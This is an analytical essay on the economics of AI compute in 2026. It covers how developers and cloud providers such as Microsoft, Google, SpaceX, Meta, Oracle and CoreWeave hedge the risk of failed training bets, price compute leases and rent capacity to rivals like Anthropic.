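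A provider that orders machines now will not sell their capacity at 2026 prices, because they will come online in 2027 or 2028. RenewEconomy's *Spitting chips* expects supply to catch up with demand around 2028, after which the rents of older chips would fall towards their running costs. For the H100, that would mean a drop of almost 90% from October's price. The forecast relies on rough estimates, and its author says the figures for 2027 and 2028 indicate only a direction. It also assumes that demand growth will slow from its present six- to tenfold a year. A slowdown seems safe to assume eventually, but its timing is hard to predict.

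The evidence supports a high recovered share for someone who already owns machines and could sell their capacity within about a year. For a 10 GW fleet that opens around 2028, it seems more prudent to assume a share between 0.3 and 0.6 than 0.7. The training bet would then need a 25% to 36% chance of success.

### A developer that rents everything

A developer that rents its compute and has no cloud customers has fewer ways to recover if its model fails. It has no machines to sell, and customers have already rejected its usual product, access to that model. It could use the rented machines to serve open-weight models, but margins there are thin, and it would be competing with cloud providers that already store the customers' data. Nadella expects much of Microsoft's margin to come from databases, storage and other services that customers buy alongside AI chips, and a pure model developer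 has few such services to offer.

A renter can sublet its capacity if its contract allows. Suppose it has leased 10 GW for five years at $12.5 billion per GW a year, and market rents fall 30% a year. If it sublets everything at the market rate, it breaks even in the first year, loses $38 billion in the second and $95 billion in the fifth, and loses about $280 billion over the whole lease. An owner with the same fleet would lose about $250 billion in present value, but would already have spent most of that money. The renter has to find new cash every year, while its failed model is bringing in little. If rents rise instead, the renter can sublet at a profit, as anyone who had signed a long lease in January 2026 could have done by October.

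Cancelling is the simplest way to get out of a compute contract, but the landlord then bears the loss and charges for the risk. At $50 billion per GW a year, a contract with a 90-day exit costs as much in 15 months as an ordinary lease costs in five years. The cancellable contract is cheaper only if the developer leaves within 15 months, or even sooner if subletting would have recovered part of the lease's cost. Some of the higher price pays for getting a large cluster immediately, so the right to cancel may cost less than this comparison implies.

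Finally, the developer can move spare machines from inference to research. This costs nothing extra and may lead to a better model, but it brings in no money to pay the rent. Developers are reluctant to move machines from research to inference. Patel argues that a company using most of its compute for inference is admitting that better models are no longer worth the investment, and that investors may start to value it as a cloud provider. A company that is already a cloud provider can make the same move as part of its ordinary business.

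## What have cloud providers and AI companies done to hedge?

Microsoft hedged by slowing its data centre expansion. It had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and $10 billion in January 2023, and it then leased data centres faster than any competitor. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that at the peak it held more than 60% of the capacity that the largest cloud companies had leased in advance. After the second quarter of 2024, it signed almost no new leases. It dropped non-binding agreements for several gigawatts in places including Phoenix, Britain and Australia, and froze about 950 MW of its own construction. In total, it paused more than 3.5 GW that would have been ready by 2028.

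### Nadella's reasons

Microsoft kept building for training with Fairwater, a group of very large sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta that it designed for OpenAI. A standard Fairwater GPU building draws about 300 MW and holds more than 150,000 GB200s. In Patel's *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI business, said the Atlanta building had about ten times the capacity that trained GPT-5. Nadella expects to also use the same machines to generate data and serve customers.

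Nadella questions whether developers will profit from good models. He said a developer may suffer a "winner's curse", in which it does the hard and expensive work, but its model becomes a commodity once someone copies it. A company with its own data and a popular product could take a capable open model, train it further and stop paying the developer. As long as several good models compete and one of them is open, Nadella sees room for Microsoft to earn money from infrastructure and applications. He therefore wants a fleet that can serve any of them.

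The evidence so far is mostly against the winner's curse, since good copies that arrive a few months late have evidently not taken away the leaders' customers. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told Nadella that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from well below 40% to over 60% during 2025, even though there were more Chinese open models than ever. In 2026, open models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on Epoch AI's index, yet Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $68 billion.

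Nadella conceded that the argument could go either way. He said his strategy would fail if everyone used a single model that kept learning from every job it did. He considers this unlikely because customers already use different models for different purposes.

Microsoft has a cheaper hedge against falling behind in models, because it has rights to OpenAI's models until about 2032. That let it start small with its own. It trained its first text model on only about 15,000 H100s, and Nadella said he did not want to use compute to duplicate GPT.

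He also worried about having OpenAI as the main tenant. He expected that any developer that grew large enough would eventually run its own data centres, which would leave Microsoft with a huge fleet and no customer for it after a few years. OpenAI's decision in 2026 to lease a whole 10 GW campus from SB Energy suggests that it is moving towards this, as he expected.

### What the pause cost Microsoft

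Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues blame Microsoft's lost ground on slow construction as much as on strategy. Oracle broke ground for OpenAI in Abilene in May 2024 and had machines running there by September 2025. The first phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin site was still not operating more than two years after work began. Oracle, Meta, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon took over sites that Microsoft had given up. Dylan Patel told Nadella that SemiAnalysis had cut its forecast of Microsoft's 2028 capacity from 12–13 GW to about 9.5 GW. Patel expected Oracle, then a fifth of Microsoft's size, to overtake it by the end of 2027.

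SemiAnalysis calculates that Microsoft's AI business is not much more profitable than Oracle's, excluding the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft. Microsoft could answer that it earns a return of 35–40% on capital, compared with about 20% for Oracle's AI investments, but Microsoft's figure covers the whole company.

Nadella would rather have many smaller customers who also buy databases and storage than one giant tenant. A provider with that strategy has to be good at attracting smaller customers. But in their most damaging criticism, the researchers report that few of the more than 140 compute buyers they talked to used Azure for managed clusters of AI chips, because competitors' services were easier to use and more reliable.

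By the end of 2026, the criticism that Microsoft was building too slowly looked justified. Abilene was already one of the world's three largest AI sites, while Microsoft's Wisconsin site was not expected to reach full size until 2028. Rents had risen during the year, so Microsoft would probably have found tenants for any capacity it had finished. At an ordinary annual rent of $12.5 billion per GW, 3.5 GW would bring in about $44 billion a year.

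The lost profit is much smaller than that. A new fleet rented out at ordinary rates for five years does not quite repay its capital with 10% interest, and some of the paused capacity would have opened only in 2027 or 2028, when rents may be lower. Microsoft has also found a second large developer to serve, Anthropic, whose draft prospectus includes a $31 billion commitment to Microsoft, according to Parekh. Microsoft clearly lost business during the shortage because of the pause. The pause would look much better if OpenAI became unable to pay Oracle, but that has not happened.

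### Google and Amazon sell to the developers they compete with

About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Google can use its TPUs for cloud customers or for Gemini, so it has a hedge without planning one for each training run. Anthropic, whose Fable 5.2 took first place from Gemini 4 in November, is one of Google's largest customers.

Anthropic has made large commitments to four companies that also train their own models. The table combines Parekh's figures for Google and Microsoft with figures from the public filing, as reported in Tesla Mag's *120,5 milliards de dollars* (2026).

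| Seller | Anthropic's commitment | Early exit | Seller's own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 90 days' notice from either side, starting in early 2027 | Grok |
| Google | $111 billion | Mostly none | Gemini |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Mostly none | Ergo |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | Mostly none | MAI |

Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft even for capacity it does not use, and can generally cancel only after a serious breach. These terms protect the sellers' income, but Google cannot take the promised chips back to train the next Gemini.

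Google has had to rent chips from SpaceX at about twice the going short-term rate. Some of these chips may serve cloud customers who want Nvidia hardware, but the price shows how expensive it can be for a company to get more capacity quickly once it has committed its own.

Amazon has less to lose by supplying its competitors, because its best open model, Ergo, is well behind the leading closed ones. It built the New Carlisle site for Anthropic and has also signed a large contract with OpenAI, so it matters little to Amazon which of the two leading developers wins. But New Carlisle depends on one tenant, the position Nadella wanted to avoid.

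Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also investors in Anthropic, according to Infobae. This reduces the conflict, because a supplier that owns shares in its customer gains when the customer's models beat its own. Google gains about 13 cents for every dollar added to Anthropic's value, in addition to what Anthropic pays it for computing capacity.

### SpaceX rents out Colossus

xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis to train Grok. In May 2026, three months after SpaceX acquired xAI, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 MW. By June the agreements also covered part of Colossus 2, for about 325,000 chips in total, at $1.25 billion a month or $15 billion a year.

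The arrangement has since more than doubled. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. According to Anthropic's October prospectus, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Neither side can give notice until January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. If Anthropic left both as early as possible, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December onwards, less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion maximum.

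Elon Musk wrote in May that the short contract term "was our request, not Anthropic's", and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* adds that he wanted to be able to take the machines back if SpaceX needed them. SpaceX also told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers for the capacity. It had a legal reason to say so. Companies must publish contracts on which their business substantially depends, and SpaceX was explaining why it did not have to publish these.

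Replacing Anthropic would be harder than that answer suggests. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reflection AI, a smaller developer, pays SpaceX $150 million a month. SpaceX would need about 20 customers that size to replace Anthropic's $3.1 billion.

### Did the hedge work, or did SpaceX lose the race?

The rental greatly improved the finances of SpaceX's AI division. In the first quarter of 2026, the division lost $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million. In the third quarter, it made an operating profit of $431 million on revenue of $7.56 billion, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*. Some of the growth came from SpaceX's purchase of the coding company Cursor in August and from increased use of Grok. But about $5 billion, two-thirds of the division's third-quarter revenue, came from one customer, which Bloomberg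 identified as Anthropic.

SpaceX will also recover the cost of the original machines quickly if the contracts last. If the 325,000 chips cost $50,000 to $70,000 each, including their share of the building, as H100 systems did in 2024, the total was $16 billion to $23 billion. Rent of $15 billion a year would cover that in 13 to 18 months, excluding running costs. It would probably take somewhat longer because some chips are newer and more expensive.

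SpaceX also had a technical reason to rent out Colossus 1. The site contains a mix of H100s, H200s and GB200s, which made it worth more to a company with more customers than it could serve than to one trying to train a large model. In a training run, the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones at every step, but separate groups of chips can answer separate customers without waiting for each other. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that Anthropic uses the site for inference because of this mix.

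SpaceX has not given up on training. In its prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, it said that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. It also described the Anthropic deal there as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. SpaceX had unused capacity in the spring of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic had none, because too few people wanted Grok, whose models had not kept up with the leaders' despite their large training runs. The rental is good evidence that SpaceX was losing the race at that point, and that a company that is behind can earn a lot from its machines while the leaders are short of them.

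SpaceX gave up some training capacity in return. SemiAnalysis estimates that such contracts cost $50 billion per GW a year, so $37 billion a year pays for about 0.75 GW. SpaceX had a total of 1.7 GW at the end of September, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. If SpaceX would have used the same share of the 0.75 GW for training as of the rest, giving it up would set its models back by about two months, by Ho and colleagues' estimate of the returns to compute. The delay is shorter if SpaceX has added chips since September, as it planned to. For a developer already behind the leaders, $37 billion a year is worth a two-month delay.

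The profit depends on Anthropic's unusually high rent, though. If Anthropic had left before the third quarter and SpaceX had rented out the same machines at a third of the price, which is closer to an ordinary rent, the AI division would have lost about $2.9 billion instead of earning $431 million. SpaceX is also increasing its exposure while the hedge makes money. Its capital expenditures that quarter were $19.6 billion, almost four times what Anthropic paid it, and went mostly to computing. To earn back the cost of the new machines, SpaceX will need either tenants at whatever rents prevail in 2027 and 2028 or a successful Grok.

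### Meta's plan to follow

Meta has gone less far. Bloomberg reported on 1 July 2026 that the company was planning a cloud business. According to The Straits Times' *Meta planning cloud business to sell AI computing power*, Meta was considering renting out chips and charging developers to use models it hosts, including its own Muse Spark. Zuckerberg had told shareholders in May that outside companies asked for such services almost every week.

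Two weeks later, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) described talks about a possible first deal, a $10 billion lease to Anthropic, but no signed contract. Neither Parekh nor Tesla Mag names Meta when listing suppliers from Anthropic's draft and public filings, though Parekh's list includes unnamed "other clouds". It is therefore doubtful that Meta has made a sale on anything like SpaceX's scale.

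Investors liked the plan, and Meta's shares rose by about 9%, but Hoffman (2026) argued in *Meta money grab is a plea to investors* that a surplus could mean Meta's AI efforts were struggling. In October 2025 Zuckerberg said that Meta's advertising and apps could profitably use far more compute than they were getting. If this is still true, Meta can use spare chips to choose posts and advertisements without supplying a rival, a hedge that most developers lack. Its interest in selling them suggests that it expects to earn more from outside customers, or that it needs revenue that investors can clearly link to its AI spending.

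When Meta's plan to rent out computing capacity became public, the company was also renting capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Doing both can make sense if the machines differ, but Meta would be competing with its own suppliers.

### Oracle and CoreWeave depend on a few tenants

Oracle and CoreWeave do not compete to train the best general-purpose model, but they take on the risk that their customers lose the training bet. OpenAI's contracts with Oracle average about $84 billion a year if they run for the typical five years, more than twice the revenue OpenAI expected for 2026. Oracle can collect the full amount only if OpenAI keeps growing quickly or investors keep funding it.

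A simple model shows how much the concentration matters. Suppose a provider keeps a share *m* of its revenue as profit, and one customer accounts for a share *c* of revenue. If that customer leaves and the provider lets its machines again at a fraction *r* of the old rent, revenue falls by *c*(1 − *r*) while costs stay about the same. The provider still breaks even if:

*r* ≥ 1 − *m*/*c*

Oracle's gross margin on this business is about 35%. The last column assumes that interest and other costs reduce the margin to 20%, as they might for a provider that borrows heavily.

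| Largest customer's share of revenue | Rent needed to break even, 35% margin | Rent needed to break even, 20% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | None |
| 50% | 30% of the old rent | 60% |
| 70% | 50% | 71% |
| 90% | 61% | 78% |

A provider that gets a fifth of its revenue from its largest customer could cover its costs even if that customer's machines sat idle. One that gets 70% from a single customer would have to rent the machines to new customers for at least half the old price to cover its costs. Oracle has revenue from databases and other software to fall back on, which a specialist such as CoreWeave lacks.

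Adding customers helps less if they are all likely to leave at the same time. CoreWeave has rented to Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, but Microsoft and Meta own enormous data centres and OpenAI is planning its own campuses. In a slump, they would probably fill their own sites first and let outside contracts expire. Musk has predicted that some of the newer cloud providers will struggle to make money, though he is not neutral because he owns a competitor.

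Other companies reduce this risk by owning only the building and leasing it for much longer. In November 2026 the developer Applied Digital leased 150 MW to a large cloud company for 18 years for about $5.4 billion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Applied Digital Stock Surges 26%*. The rent is about $2 billion per GW a year, a small fraction of what SpaceX charges with chips included, but the tenant has an investment-grade credit rating and takes the risk that its chips go out of date. Investors still worry about Applied Digital's debt, which equals 124% of its market value, because the building will not bring in rent until 2028.

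### The cost of supplying a rival

Anthropic used Colossus 1 to raise the usage limits on its coding agent, Claude Code, and to stop restricting paying subscribers at peak hours. These restrictions had been its most obvious weakness, so SpaceX in effect helped a competitor keep customers who might otherwise have left.

Those customers would probably not have gone to Grok, however, because OpenAI had stronger models and was offering higher limits at the time. SpaceX therefore gave up few sales, and it received about 29 cents of every dollar of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A company nearer the front of the race, such as Google, has more to lose by supplying its rivals. Gemini was among the top three models in November, and some of the customers Anthropic cannot serve would choose it.

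The direct effect on the rival's models is small. Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, so another 300 MW would have added about a fifth. Even if Anthropic had used all of it for training, it would have gained only about three weeks of progress. Over a longer period, the extra revenue matters more, since Anthropic can spend it on chips and research.

Refusing to sell compute to a rival would hurt it only if it could not get the capacity elsewhere. That happens when compute is scarce, which is also when rents are highest and the seller gives up the most income by refusing. In a glut, the rival would rent from someone else, and the seller would lose a tenant without hurting it.

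Selling compute to a rival also gives the supplier some power over it. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, notes that the SpaceX contracts can end before Anthropic's replacement capacity arrives. Anthropic expects about $45.8 billion of longer-term purchases and leases in the year to September 2027, compared with $37 billion a year at SpaceX. SpaceX charges three to four times the ordinary price, so it would supply only about a fifth of the chips this combined spending buys, but Anthropic would still struggle to replace them at 90 days' notice. Musk told the DealBook Summit in November that he would end the contracts if he thought Anthropic was doing something "really terrible for the world", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO*.

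Using this power would cost SpaceX heavily, because it now relies on Anthropic for most of its AI revenue. The power also may not last, because Anthropic has begun to lease chips directly and place them in data centres that partners run for it, a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, doubts that Anthropic can expand this programme quickly enough to do without rented capacity in 2027. He says in Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX CFO Sees No ‘Magic Wand’ For Anthropic’s Data Center Plans* that short contracts bring a much higher return and let SpaceX keep capacity available for Grok.

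The two companies' accounts of what comes next are hard to reconcile. Infobae describes an unconfirmed summary of an Anthropic meeting with analysts, in which the SpaceX contract would not continue past mid-2027. Musk says Anthropic told him it would most likely want another 10 GW. That would cost about $500 billion a year at SpaceX's current prices. Even at an ordinary rent, it would cost $125 billion a year, almost twice Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.
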